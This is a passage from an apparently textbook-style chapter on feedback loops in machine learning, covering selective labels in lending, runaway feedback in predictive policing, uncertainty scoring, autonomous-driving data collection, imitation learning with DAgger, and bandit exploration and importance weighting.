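The convergence theorem assumes that the organisation sees an outcome for every case, but our lender does not. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that missing outcomes can ruin retraining even if nobody reacts to the model.

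Their counterexample has two kinds of applicant. Nine in ten have the feature *x* = −1, one in ten has *x* = 1, and all of them would repay. The lender's model has a single parameter θ, which ranges from 0 to some maximum B. The model gives each applicant the score θ*x* and converts it into a probability of repayment with the usual logistic curve. The lender approves everyone whose score is at least zero. A higher θ raises the predicted repayment of the small group and lowers that of the large one, so if the lender saw every applicant's outcome, the best fit would be θ = 0 and it would approve everyone.

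If the lender starts with any θ above zero, it approves only the applicants with *x* = 1, who all repay. A higher θ always fits these records better, so retraining moves θ to B, as far from the right model as it can go. With B = 5, the model predicts that the refused applicants would repay 0.7% of the time, when all of them would. Its average loss on the accepted applicants looks excellent, at about 0.007, but on the whole population it is 4.5, compared with 0.69 for the model that approves everyone.

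The model in this example is deliberately crude. It cannot represent the fact that everyone repays, because it has no term that raises all the predictions together. The example proves that retraining on accepted cases can end arbitrarily far from the right model, but it does not show how often this happens to lenders that use richer models.

Valdrighi and colleagues' correction, Robust RRM, returns the refused applicants to the training data without assuming what their outcomes would have been. For each refused applicant, the lender states the lowest and highest plausible probabilities of repayment, *l* and *u*. The expected loss is linear in the true probability, so it is largest at *l* or *u*. The method trains on a smooth approximation of this worst-case loss for refused applicants and on the ordinary loss for accepted ones.

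They prove that the retrained models end up no further from the stable point than

κ/(1 − η), where η = εβ/γ.

The stable point is the one that retraining would reach if every outcome were visible, and κ is the largest difference that the missing outcomes can make to a single round of retraining. κ shrinks as the lender refuses fewer people or narrows the range between *l* and *u*. The proof shows that the models stay within the stated distance of the stable point, but not that they converge.

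A model can be close to the right one and still make the wrong decisions. In the two-point example, suppose the lender knows nothing about the refused applicants, so *l* = 0 and *u* = 1. The formula then gives θ ≈ 0.105 instead of B, a great improvement. But the model now predicts that the refused applicants would repay 47% of the time, so their score is still below zero and the lender keeps refusing nine applicants in ten.

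The lender can do better by assuming a limit L on how quickly the repayment rate changes between similar applicants, like the half-point limit on credit scores in the previous section. If the rate changes by at most 15 percentage points for each unit of *x*, the refused applicants must repay at least 70% of the time, because they are two units away from a group that always repays. The correction then gives θ = 0, and the lender approves everybody. The lender cannot establish L from records of accepted applicants, so Valdrighi and colleagues suggest using expert judgement or a sample of randomly approved applicants. In a simulation where the true limit was 0.15, their cautious estimate of L was 0.457 from 200 random approvals and still 0.207 from 10,000.

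The test of the method used a simulated lender that received 100,000 applications a round and retrained 400 times. The credit scores came from an American dataset. After each round, the simulation raised or lowered people's scores depending on how likely they were to repay and how favourably the model had rated them. The training objective also penalised differences between the average scores of Black and white applicants. For comparison, one version of the lender had access to every outcome.

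Robust RRM stayed closer to the fully informed lender's stable point than any other method, and closely matched that lender's loss. Over the 400 rounds, the models had accepted enough different people to narrow the average range for refused applicants from the full 100 percentage points to about 8. Training on accepted applicants alone did worse, as did pooling the accepted applicants from several recent rounds. Pooling hardly differed from using only the latest round, presumably because similar models had accepted similar people. One standard correction, which divides by the probability that the lender would observe each outcome, failed completely because that probability is zero for anyone below a fixed cut-off. The substitute the researchers used did not fix the problem.

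These results are encouraging, but the main experiments gave the method the true value of L. An estimate from 2,000 random approvals was almost twice the true value. Using it increased the distance to the stable point from 0.212 to 0.363 but raised the loss by only 0.001, so the method seems fairly tolerant of a poor estimate, at least in this simulation. The refused applicants there were also poor risks on the whole, with average bounds of about 16% and 24% on their chance of repaying. The lender in our example has a harder problem, because it refuses a group that would repay 85% of the time.

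### A system that improves only where it already goes

A system can also get stuck without making a mistake at the start. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with their virtual assistant, which finds good deals on Amazon and so visits Amazon more often. Its developers train it on a simulated web, which they refine using the pages it visits. The simulation of Amazon therefore improves, and the assistant gets better at using the site. It then gets better results on Amazon than elsewhere and eventually visits no other site, although some may have much better deals.

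Jiang and his co-authors call this the *bootstrap problem*. A system's choices determine its new data, the data determine its next choices, and any bias in the choices can grow with each round. The lender's estimate for group B stays the same, but the assistant's preference for Amazon grows stronger, because practice makes Amazon a better choice for this assistant. A single visit to another shop might not correct this, because the assistant could handle the unfamiliar site badly, miss the better deal, and count the result as further evidence for Amazon.

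The assistant is a thought experiment, and Jiang and colleagues do not measure how often deployed systems behave this way. Their main argument is that developers of a system meant to keep learning must avoid stable points, because a system that reaches one learns nothing new from its data. Perdomo and colleagues, by contrast, regard a stable point as desirable, because a model that has reached one no longer needs retraining. Jiang and colleagues concede that even the best possible model for a fixed dataset or simulator is a stable point.

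The two views apply to different tasks. A model that no longer needs attention may suit a bank that sees every outcome and scores a population that changes little. Such a model would be a failure for a shopping assistant, because new shops open and old ones change their pages. Jiang and colleagues propose active data collection as a remedy.

### Patrols that find crime where they are sent

In predictive policing, bias grows and the recorded outcomes depend on where the system sends patrols. A police department uses past incidents to predict where crime will occur, sends patrols there, and adds the incidents they discover to its data. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign and colleagues (2017) model this loop with an urn, the standard device in probability theory for self-reinforcing processes.

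The urn contains balls of two colours, one for each of two areas. Every day the department draws a ball at random, sends its patrol to the matching area, and puts the ball back, so each area's chance of receiving the patrol equals its share of the balls. If the patrol discovers an incident, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

If the two areas have the same crime rate, their shares of the patrols eventually settle at a random split, which need not be half and half. The fewer balls the urn starts with, the more widely that split varies. If it starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely, so there is a 40% chance that one area ends up with more than 80% of the patrols. If it starts with ten of each, the long-run shares will usually lie between about 30% and 70%. In both cases, the department's records would show a difference in crime that does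 not exist.

When the rates differ, the share of patrols going to the area with the higher rate approaches 100%, but this can take a very long time. Leaving chance aside, if a patrol discovers an incident on 10% of its visits to one area and 11% of its visits to the other, an urn that starts with ten balls of each colour would need about 290,000 patrols before the second area received twice as many as the first. That is nearly 800 years at one patrol a day. If the second area had twice as much crime, the same shift would take about 250 patrols. For areas with similar crime rates, the luck of the first few discoveries probably matters more than this slow drift.

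Departments also receive reports from residents, regardless of where they send patrols. Ensign and colleagues find that these reports weaken the feedback loop but don't eliminate it. Suppose one area has twice as much crime as the other, and residents of each area report incidents at the same daily rate as a patrol there would discover them. If patrols were allocated in proportion to crime, the first area would receive 67% of them. It ends up with 73%, because the department still counts the incidents its patrols discover, and more patrols discover more incidents.

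Their correction discards some of the discovered incidents. The more often patrols visit an area, the more likely the department is to leave out an incident they find there. If an area receives a share *s* of the patrols, the department drops each of its discoveries with probability *s*. With crime rates λ₁ and λ₂, the average number of balls added per day is then

*s* × λ₁ × (1 − *s*) for the first area, and (1 − *s*) × λ₂ × *s* for the second.

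The factor *s*(1 − *s*) appears in both, so new balls arrive in the ratio of the true crime rates. In the example with 10% and 11%, the second area's share approaches 52%. Ensign and colleagues also found the loop in simulations based on Oakland, California.

The correction depends on two assumptions. The first is that the department chooses its patrols by something like the random draw, so that both areas keep receiving some. If it always sent its patrol to the area with more recorded incidents, the other area would soon drop out of the data, and discarding records from the favoured area would not bring it back. The second is that the incidents patrols discover reflect the true amount of crime. If officers record minor offences in one area and overlook them in another, the corrected system will learn that difference in recording.

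### When retraining does little harm

The loop causes little trouble when the organisation sees an outcome for every case. A model that forecasts tomorrow's temperature can be checked against the actual temperature whatever it predicted. If people react to the predictions, the convergence theorem applies, but the stable model may still not be a good one.

Varied users can also keep a system from repeating the same few actions. Customers who ask for products that Amazon does not stock force the shopping assistant to go elsewhere. Suppose a lender predicts repayment from income and then subtracts a fixed amount for anyone in group B. Some applicants from group B will have incomes high enough to pass anyway, and their repayments will show that the deduction is too large. This helps the rest of the group only if the same deduction applies at every income. The lender with five records can't correct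 its error this way, because it knows nothing useful about its applicants besides their group.

Decisions often contain some accidental randomness too. If the department sent patrols to areas at random, regardless of its records, the incidents they found would reflect the crime rates and there would be no loop. If clerical slips led the lender to approve one in every hundred applicants whom its policy would refuse, it would make three loans a month to group B. At the true repayment rate of 85%, about twenty such loans would on average bring its estimate up to 80%, so the lender would find its mistake in roughly seven months. This works only if the slips are unrelated to whether an applicant will repay, unlike the approvals of the loan officer who knew which applicants had steady jobs.

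## Finding the gaps and collecting data to fill them

A lender that relies on clerical slips to discover its mistake about group B will wait about seven months. It could act sooner if its system showed that the estimate for group B is based on five loans, while the one for group A is based on thousands. An estimate of 60% looks the same whether it comes from five records or five million. Researchers have therefore developed scores for how little information a model's training data contain about a given case, and organisations can use them to decide what data to collect next.

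### Scoring how unfamiliar a case is

The simplest score uses a *visit count*, the number of records in the log for a given combination of situation and action. The score is high when the count is low. A common formula is 1/√*n*, where *n* is the count, because the typical error of an average shrinks at that rate. Group A, with 8,400 records, scores 0.01, and group B, with five, scores 0.45. Counting fails when situations never repeat exactly. No two camera images are identical, so every new image has a count of zero and looks as novel as any other. An engineer can group similar images and count the images in each group, but the grouping then determines which images are treated as new.

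To build an *ensemble*, a developer trains several models, say five neural networks, on the same data from different random starting points. The score for the new case is the variance of their predictions, which measures how much the models disagree. Where records are plentiful, the data constrain the models to similar predictions, but where records are scarce, the predictions can diverge. Because the models share their data and design, they can also make the same mistake. Five logistic regressions fitted to accepted borrowers would all extend the same smooth trend to refused applicants, and their agreement would be no evidence that the trend holds for those applicants.

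A *Bayesian last layer* needs only one network. The network turns each input *x* into a list of numbers φ(*x*), called features, and its last layer makes a prediction from a weighted sum of them. The developer keeps the earlier layers fixed and calculates how uncertain the last layer's weights still are after training. The score is

φ(*x*)ᵀ Σ φ(*x*),

where the matrix Σ describes that remaining uncertainty. It is high for combinations of features that were rare in training. The method fails if the earlier layers discard whatever makes a case new. A network that has learned to tell cars from pedestrians might give a horse nearly the same features as a car, and then the last layer cannot flag the horse. Researchers call this *feature collapse*.

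Distance and density scores compare the new case directly with the training inputs. The *Mahalanobis distance*, for example, measures how far the case is from the centre of the training data, relative to how much the data vary in each direction. A density score estimates how common similar inputs were in the training data. Neither measures whether the difference affects the prediction. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) contrasts two changes in the inputs to a classifier. Predictions stayed accurate after one change because the training data had covered the region around the boundary between the classes, but accuracy fell after the other because the training data had included no examples near that boundary.

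### Separating ignorance from noise

A prediction can be uncertain because data are scarce or because the outcome is partly random. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of data, and more data would reduce it. Noise, which statisticians call *aleatoric* uncertainty, would remain even if the true probabilities were known. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, divide the expected squared error of a prediction into three terms:

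noise + spread of the plausible answers + (prediction − average plausible answer)².

The "plausible answers" are the possible true values that the data have not ruled out. Epistemic uncertainty is the sum of the last two terms. Disagreement among the models in an ensemble estimates the spread, but it doesn't capture the final term, which is large when all the models err in the same direction.

Suppose the lender also has 10,000 loans on record for a group C, and half of them were repaid. If the lender initially treated every repayment rate as equally likely, its uncertainty about the next loan to each group would be as follows.

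| | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|
| Loans on record | 5 | 10,000 |
| Loans repaid | 3 | 5,000 |
| Total uncertainty | 0.245 | 0.250 |
| Noise | 0.214 | 0.250 |
| Epistemic uncertainty | 0.031 | 0.000025 |

A lender that collected data where epistemic uncertainty was highest would correctly choose group B. If it used total uncertainty instead, it would choose group C, about which it has almost nothing left to learn.

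A system that seeks novelty can get trapped if it confuses noise with something it could still learn. For example, a robot might always go wherever its predictions have been worst. In each ordinary room, its squared error starts at 1 and halves with every visit. In front of a television showing static, the error is 0.3 on every visit, because nothing can predict the next frame. After two visits to each room, the error in each has fallen to 0.25, below the 0.3 for static, so the robot spends the rest of its time watching static, although it could still learn from the rooms. Jiang and colleagues call such signals stochastic traps, and suggest modelling the noise explicitly so that the system can subtract it. Ensembles also avoid this trap in principle, because with enough data all the models learn to predict the same average grey and stop disagreeing.

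Ke, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Dynamics Model in Reinforcement Learning by Incorporating the Long Term Future*, train an exploring program to seek sequences of events to which its model assigns a low probability. They point out that random exploration wastes much of its time in regions the model already predicts well. Their score can also waste time, by favoring events that are unlikely only because they are random. Any particular sequence of ten fair coin tosses has a probability of 1 in 1,024, however many tosses a model has trained on.

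In *Learning Awareness Models*, Amos, Dinh and colleagues (2018) avoided the problem by using an environment with almost no noise. They simulated a robot hand with 13 motors and 132 sensor readings above an object of random shape and size, which the hand could detect only by touch. A planner chose the movements that maximised the *entropy*, or spread, of the model's predictions over the next 100 steps. Only the choice of object was random, so an uncertain prediction meant either that the model was poor or that the hand had not yet touched enough of the object. With this planner, the hand began to play with the object. When the hand was not touching the object, a model trained on these movements identified the shape better than one trained on a fixed grasping routine.

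The planner worked well only after the researchers added random variation to its movements, because otherwise the episodes were too similar. They tested active collection only in simulation. On a real hand, they recorded preprogrammed grasps of a foam wedge. The wedge sometimes turned by 10 to 20 degrees during a grasp, but the data did not include this rotation, and this kind of noise could distort an entropy score.

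### How well the scores predict error

Testing these scores is difficult because nobody knows the true epistemic uncertainty in a real dataset. Wizgall and colleagues kept the inputs of 13 real datasets but generated the outcomes from random functions with known noise, so that they could calculate the true uncertainty. They compared 17 methods on 312 tasks and measured the correlation between each method's ranking of cases and the true ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and were higher for noise, at 0.42 to 0.86. One method ranked cases almost identically for both, so its two scores gave little more information than either alone.

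The results also show that feature collapse lowers scores. Two methods that place a Bayesian layer on learned features scored 0.65 and 0.38. The better one uses *spectral normalisation*, a constraint on the network's layers that helps to keep different inputs apart, although the two methods also differ in how they build the last layer. Adding the constraint to four other methods that estimate uncertainty from a single network's features raised their correlations by about 0.1, but adding it to ensembles made no difference.

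A method that does well on familiar data can still miss unfamiliar cases. Wizgall and his co-authors trained models on the chemical measurements of white wines, then checked whether each method's epistemic score was higher for red wines than for white wines held out of training. They repeated the test with red and white wines that were equally far from the training data. The table shows the probability that a red wine scored higher than a white one. Guessing would give 0.5.

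| Score | All wines | Wines matched for distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance alone | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| Best two methods on the main test | 0.98 | 0.53 and 0.55 |
| Ensemble of neural networks | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Classifier trained on both colours | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The classifier's result shows that the matched wines still differed in how their features combined. The two methods that did best on the main test hardly responded to this difference, and the ensemble detected only part of it. A team that relies on one score may therefore fill the gaps that score detects and leave the others open. These tests covered only numerical predictions from tables of data, so the figures may not apply to camera images or language.

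Work in other fields is broadly consistent with this. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026) uses an ensemble of five models to predict how quickly the plasma in a fusion device becomes unstable. The models disagreed more about cases further from the training data (correlation 0.73), and errors were larger where they disagreed more. But on the most unfamiliar cases, the true value fell outside the predicted range too often, so the ensemble could rank its errors but not show how large the worst would be. In *Modular Bayesian Foundation Models* (2026), which tests models of sensor and other time-series data, uncertainty also rose with distance overall, with some reversals. For models that combine images and text, *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Pre-trained VLMs via Riemannian Flow Matching* (2026) found that the gaps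 between good and bad uncertainty scores widened on unusual images, such as sketches, and that its own density score performed best.

All of these scores need a case to score, so they can flag a strange junction only once a car has photographed it.

### Getting new data or choosing among old data

A high score identifies a gap, but only active collection brings in new cases to fill it. *Prioritised training* replays some existing records more often. *Active learning*, in the usual sense, selects cases the developer already holds for someone to label. Jiang and colleagues stress that active collection has to come first, because the other two methods use only existing data.

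Active learning would not help the lender. It would select the most informative refused applications for labeling, but no annotator can tell from an application whether a loan that was never made would have been repaid. The method suits images better, since a person can mark the cyclist in a stored photograph.

Jiang and colleagues divide data collection into *offline* and *online*. In offline collection, a separate process gathers the data, as when a developer whose assistant knows little about song lyrics downloads them with a program. This can supply data the deployed system would never encounter, but it is expensive and depends on people noticing what is missing. Online collection uses data from the system's own interactions, which is cheap to gather but tends to repeat the system's existing biases. Either kind can be active if the developer selects data according to what the model would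 learn from it.

### From a trigger to a silent test

Companies that operate many vehicles combine the two. Their cars encounter situations in ordinary use, and software selects the few recordings worth keeping. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) recommends that a vehicle record when a *trigger* fires, meaning that it has detected an event on a list, such as emergency braking, a sharp turn, a close encounter with another road user or disagreement within the perception system. Triggers can catch only the kinds of events their designers listed, and none may fire when the perception system misses an object and the car drives past it without any sign of uncertainty.

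The vehicle then uploads the clip, and the company labels it. *Mining For Scenarios To Help Better Train Our AVs* (2022) describes how the robotaxi developer Motional does this. A larger perception system, running in the cloud with far more computing power than the car has, reprocesses the recorded sensor data to produce the labels. Comparing these labels with what the car detected at the time reveals objects that the car missed, even if no trigger fired, but not objects that both systems missed. Motional adds the missed objects to a dataset for retraining. When it expanded to Santa Monica, for instance, its cars began to encounter many more pedestrians carrying surfboards, which its data from other cities had lacked.

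Motional's engineers can also search the recordings by hundreds of attributes, such as a car cutting in at a certain speed. *Omnitag, ML-Powered Multimodal Data Mining Framework* (Ho, 2025) describes a later Motional system that uses machine learning for such searches rather than fixed rules. Labelling has also become more elaborate. In *DriveFoundry* (2026), one process labels objects, lanes and signals, and another links the driver's decisions to things in the scene. If the second process lacks evidence for an explanation, it sends the clip back for more labelling.

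Companies collect driving data on a large scale, although most of the figures are self-reported or second-hand. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the Long Tail* reports daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) credits Tesla with more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving data, and describes a Waymo model that flags poor driving across more than 100 million autonomous miles. These totals don't show how much of the unobserved region the data cover, since most miles resemble miles already driven. Motional claims that its cars are "improving automatically", but its article gives no measurements of the improvement.

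Once the company has retrained the model, it can run the new version beside the old one in *shadow mode*. The new version computes driving decisions from the same camera images, but those decisions don't control the car. The software records where the two versions' outputs differ, and these differences can trigger the next round of data collection. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes Tesla as using this approach in customers' cars, though it relies on other sources for the details.

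Silent running works well for testing predictions that the car's own behaviour does not affect, such as whether the shape ahead is a pedestrian, but it is much weaker for testing decisions. Suppose the old version brakes for a cyclist and the new one would have steered around him. The log records what happened after the car braked, but not whether the cyclist would have moved into the car's new path, just as a lender's records don't show whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The new version then receives images from the car that braked, not from where its own steering would have put the car, so the test never shows how it would handle the results of its own decisions.

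Researchers call a test of this kind *open-loop*, and one in which the model's choices affect what it meets next *closed-loop*. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that a driving model given further open-loop training planned collision-free paths in 76.5% of open-loop tests in simulation, while a version given closed-loop training did so in only 53.4%. The paper suggests that the second version scored lower because the closed-loop simulator carried out only the first point of each planned path before the model planned again. Training therefore improved only that point, whereas the open-loop test scored the whole path. A silent comparison of complete plans could similarly mark a model down for movements it would have revised before making them.

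### Letting the learner reach its own mistakes

The same problem affects training. In *imitation learning*, a model learns to act by copying an expert. The simplest form is *behaviour cloning*, in which the developer fits the model to recordings of what the expert did. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of how to return from the edge. The model makes a small error, drifts into a position the expert never occupied, and is then more likely to make another error.

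Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the worst case. If a model errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, then over a task of *T* steps its extra cost can be as high as

*T*²ε,

where each step costs between 0 and 1. One factor of *T* arises because the model has *T* chances to make its first error, and the other because that error can spoil all the steps that remain.

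Ross and his co-authors proposed an algorithm called *DAgger*, short for Dataset Aggregation, that gathers the missing examples. The expert first performs the task, and the developer trains a model on the recording. The model then performs the task itself, while the expert states what he would have done in each situation it reaches. The developer adds these answers to the earlier data, trains a new model on everything, and repeats the process. When the model drifts to the edge of the lane, the expert's answer is to steer back, and the next model learns from it. After enough rounds, the worst-case extra cost is roughly

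*uT*ε.

Here ε is the error rate in situations the model itself reaches, and *u* is the largest penalty a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The total penalty now grows in proportion to *T*.

For a numerical case, suppose a car errs in one steering decision in a thousand. If it learned by plain imitation, assume that after its first error it never gets back on course. If it learned by DAgger, assume that each error costs at most five wrong steps. The expected number of wrong steps is then:

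| Steps in the task | Plain imitation, no recovery | DAgger, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 1.0 |
| 400 | 70.5 | 2.0 |

Doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the first figure and doubles the second. The comparison is somewhat biased in DAgger's favor, because its model has to handle a wider range of situations and so may err more often than one time in a thousand.

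The guarantee depends on several assumptions. An expert must be available to give the right action in any situation the model reaches, including ones the expert would never have reached. The model must be flexible enough to copy the expert well across all the collected situations. The number of rounds must grow roughly with *uT*, and the proof also requires a strongly convex training loss. Most importantly, mistakes must be recoverable. If one error can ruin everything that follows, as when a car drives off a cliff, *u* can be as large as *T* and the quadratic growth returns.

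Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. A human expert supplied the steering, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. Plain imitation did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were all much alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never after fifteen. In Super Mario Bros., plain imitation often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching one, so its recordings did not show how to get free. DAgger's early models also got stuck, but DAgger recorded what the expert would do in those positions, and later models learned from this how to escape.

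Later work suggests that plain imitation is not always so bad. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) points out that longer demonstrations also contain more examples. The numerical case above holds the error rate at one in a thousand regardless of task length, but a model trained on 400-step demonstrations has four times as many examples as one trained on the same number of 100-step demonstrations. The paper bounds the chance that the model departs from the expert anywhere in a run. With a suitable training loss, this bound falls as the number of demonstrations rises and does not depend on their length. Since a departure can spoil at most *T* steps, the expected number of spoiled steps grows at most in proportion to *T*.

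Their result assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that one policy covers every step, and that the model can represent that policy exactly. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the model's relative performance did not get worse as tasks got longer. Foster and colleagues still expect interactive methods such as DAgger to help in practice, but think existing theory is too coarse to explain why.

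Unlike moves in a board game or words in a text, a robot's or vehicle's controls, such as the steering angle, can take any value, so a model will never match the expert's actions exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that small errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that would settle down if left alone. The proof is another two-worlds argument, using two systems that respond differently to the controls but cannot be told apart from the expert's demonstrations. A model that copies the expert closely enough to do well on the demonstrations will make at least one of the two systems unstable.

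The theorem covers models whose actions vary smoothly with the current situation, so it may not apply to more complicated models. In simulations, Simchowitz and colleagues reduced the error by having the model commit to four or eight actions at a time. Plain imitation also works if the expert's demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path, which improves coverage. But if the system is unstable to begin with, no method that learns only from demonstrations can, in general, avoid exponential growth in error.

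DAgger adds training data for situations the model handles badly, but the model must be in control to reach them. A simulated kart that falls off its track returns to the middle unharmed, whereas a car on a public road needs a safety driver. When that driver takes over, the company records an expert's response to a situation the system drove into, much as in DAgger. But the recording starts only when the driver intervenes, so smaller errors that the driver tolerates go uncorrected.

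## Trying uncertain actions in a live system

To learn about the applicants it would normally refuse, a lender has to approve some of them. It has no equivalent of a safety driver, who can show what a car should have done at a junction. The lender therefore needs a rule for deciding how many of these applicants to approve and when to stop. Research on the bandit problem has produced many such rules, and most of those used in practice are versions of ε-greedy, upper confidence bound or Thompson sampling.

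### Rules for choosing when to explore

An *ε-greedy* system chooses an action at random with a small fixed probability, ε, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value.

The lender has no reason to refuse applicants from group A at random, since each refusal would forgo 50 on average and reveal nothing. It can keep approving all of group A and approve each applicant from group B with a probability of 5%, which gives about 15 loans a month. This rule is easy to run, but it makes the same number of loans whether the estimate for group B rests on five records or five thousand. Random choices also rarely produce the long sequences of unusual actions that some tasks require.

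An *upper confidence bound* system, or UCB, explores where its records are thin. In each situation it takes the action with the highest

estimated value + bonus for uncertainty.

Adding a bonus for uncertainty reverses the pessimistic rule for offline learning, which subtracts a penalty. In simple bandit problems with payoffs between 0 and 1, a common bonus is √(2 ln *t* / *n*), where *t* is the number of decisions so far and *n* is the number of times the system has taken that action. The bonus shrinks each time the system tries the action and grows slowly otherwise, so the system eventually returns to neglected actions.

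A simpler version uses the upper end of a confidence interval, called the upper confidence bound (UCB). With three repayments from five loans, the upper end of a 95% interval for group B's repayment rate is about 95%. Lending breaks even at 80%, so the lender approves all 300 applicants. If only 60% of them repay, the upper end drops below 70% and the lending stops. UCB works because lending on an overly optimistic estimate soon produces the repayment data needed to correct it, whereas an overly pessimistic estimate prevents the loans that would show it was wrong.

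*Thompson sampling* randomly draws a value for each action from the system's current beliefs, then takes the action with the highest draw. Suppose the lender originally treated every repayment rate as equally likely. After its five loans, it should see about a 10% chance that group B's rate is above 80%. For each applicant, it draws a rate from these beliefs and lends if the draw is above 80%, so it approves about 30 of the 300. As the records accumulate, the draws cluster around the true rate and the lender approves nearly everyone or nearly no one.

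The table assumes that the lender knows by the end of each month who has repaid.

| | ε-greedy, 5% | UCB | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to group B in the first month | 15 | 300 | 30 |
| Expected result if 60% repay | −1,500 | −30,000 | −3,000 |
| Expected result if 85% repay | 375 | 7,500 | 750 |
| Loans in the second month if 60% repaid | 15 | 0 | about 1 |
| Loans in the second month if 85% repaid | 15 or 300 | 300 | about 150 |

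The ε-greedy lender switches to approving everyone once its estimate passes 80%. If the true rate is 85%, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that it will have switched after one month.

UCB seems too risky here mainly because the outcomes arrive in batches. If the lender could update after every loan and the repayment rate stayed at 60%, the upper end would fall below 80% after about 20 more loans, at a cost of about 2,000. If it had to wait a year for the outcomes, it would lose the 360,000 calculated earlier. A lender with slow feedback would need to cap the number of trial loans or use a rule that spreads them out.

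### What a 5% trial costs

Suppose the lender chooses the fixed 5% trial and runs it for a year. It makes 180 loans to group B. If the true repayment rate is 85%, the standard error of its estimate is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 180) ≈ 0.027,

or 2.7 percentage points. The lender can then easily tell 85% from 60%. The chance that its estimate ends up below 80%, leading it to refuse a profitable group, is about 3%.

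If the lender is right that the rate is 60%, each trial loan loses 100 on average, so a year of trial loans costs 18,000, about 4% of the 420,000 that group A brings in. If the true rate is 85%, the trial earns 4,500, and lending to all of group B afterwards earns another 7,500 a month.

Whether the lender should take this bet depends on how long it will use the answer. Let *q* be the probability it gives to the 85% world, with 60% as the only alternative. Over the trial year alone, the expected gain is positive only if

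4,500*q* > 18,000(1 − *q*),

which requires *q* to be above 80%. If the lender counts one further year of lending to the whole group, the gain in the good world rises to 94,500, and the trial pays as long as *q* is above 16%. At the earlier odds of 2.5 to 1 against the good world, *q* is about 29%. Over two years the trial is therefore worth about 14,000 on average, even though the lender thinks it will probably lose money.

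A smaller trial is cheaper but less informative. At 1%, the lender would make 36 loans in the year and risk 3,600, but the standard error would be about 6 points. These sums cover only the lender's money, not the harm a default does to the borrower.

### Propensities and importance weighting

The trial loans can also help the lender to judge policies that it has never used, provided that it stored the propensity of each decision. The method is *importance weighting*. For *n* logged decisions, it estimates the average payoff of a new policy as

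(1/*n*) × Σ [π_new(*a*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) / π_old(*a*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)] × *y*ᵢ,

where *y*ᵢ is the payoff from decision *i*. A record counts for more if the new policy would take the logged action more often than the old policy did. To evaluate lending to everyone in group B, the lender gives each trial loan a weight of 1/0.05 = 20. An applicant has a one in twenty chance of getting a loan and counts twenty times if that happens, so on average each applicant counts once. The estimate is therefore right on average.

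A single estimate can still be very inaccurate. Suppose the lender made 15 trial loans in a month. Each represents 20 applicants, so one more default lowers the estimated monthly profit by 10,000.

| Defaults among 15 loans | Estimated monthly profit from lending to all of group B | Chance if 85% repay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 1 | 20,000 | 23% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 29% |
| 3 | 0 | 22% |
| 4 or more | −10,000 or worse | 18% |

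The true figure is 7,500, but an estimate from one month's records has a standard error of about 14,000, which makes it too noisy to use. A year's records reduce the standard error to about 4,000, which agrees with the 2.7 points above.

Noise increases with the number of possible actions. If a log spreads its choices evenly over *K* actions, a policy that always takes one particular action in each situation matches only about one record in *K*. Some analysts avoid weighting by using the *direct method*, which fits a model of outcomes to the log and uses its predictions. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) compared the direct method with weighting on about 10,000 recommendations from the online fashion shop ZOZOTOWN. The policy under test had a true click rate of 0.420%. The direct method gave a narrow 95% interval, 0.438% to 0.474%, that excluded the true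 rate. The weighted estimates gave intervals that contained the true rate but were about 0.8 percentage points wide, nearly twice the rate.

*Doubly robust* estimators combine these methods by predicting every outcome with a model and using the weighted records to correct the model's errors. The estimate is right on average if either the model or the propensities are right, but it will still be noisy if the log is small.

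Weighting fails completely where the propensity is zero. Suppose an analyst applies the formula to the lender's records from before the trial to evaluate lending to everyone. Group A contributes 35,000 a month and group B contributes nothing, because the log contains no group B approvals to weight, so the formula returns 35,000. The true figure is 5,000 if group B repays 60% of the time and 42,500 if it repays 85%. A log from a UCB system can have the same defect, since UCB usually chooses actions without randomness.

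Engineers can guard against this by mixing some uniform randomness into every decision. Yuan (2026), in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, does so for a small language model that picks one answer from a list. With *K* options, the logged system chooses option *a* with probability

0.9 × (the model's own probability for *a*) + 0.1/*K*.

With ten options, each therefore has at least a 1% chance. Yuan notes that training does not constrain the model's probabilities for options the system never takes. In his log of customers' banking queries, 58% of the recorded mistakes were answers other than the one the model ranked highest, so the system could only have chosen them by chance. A model that learned from both its right and its wrong answers was 2.6 points more accurate than one that learned only from the right ones, which Yuan describes as the common practice.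 The feedback was simulated from known correct answers, so real users' reactions might be less informative.

### Hiring with an uncertainty bonus

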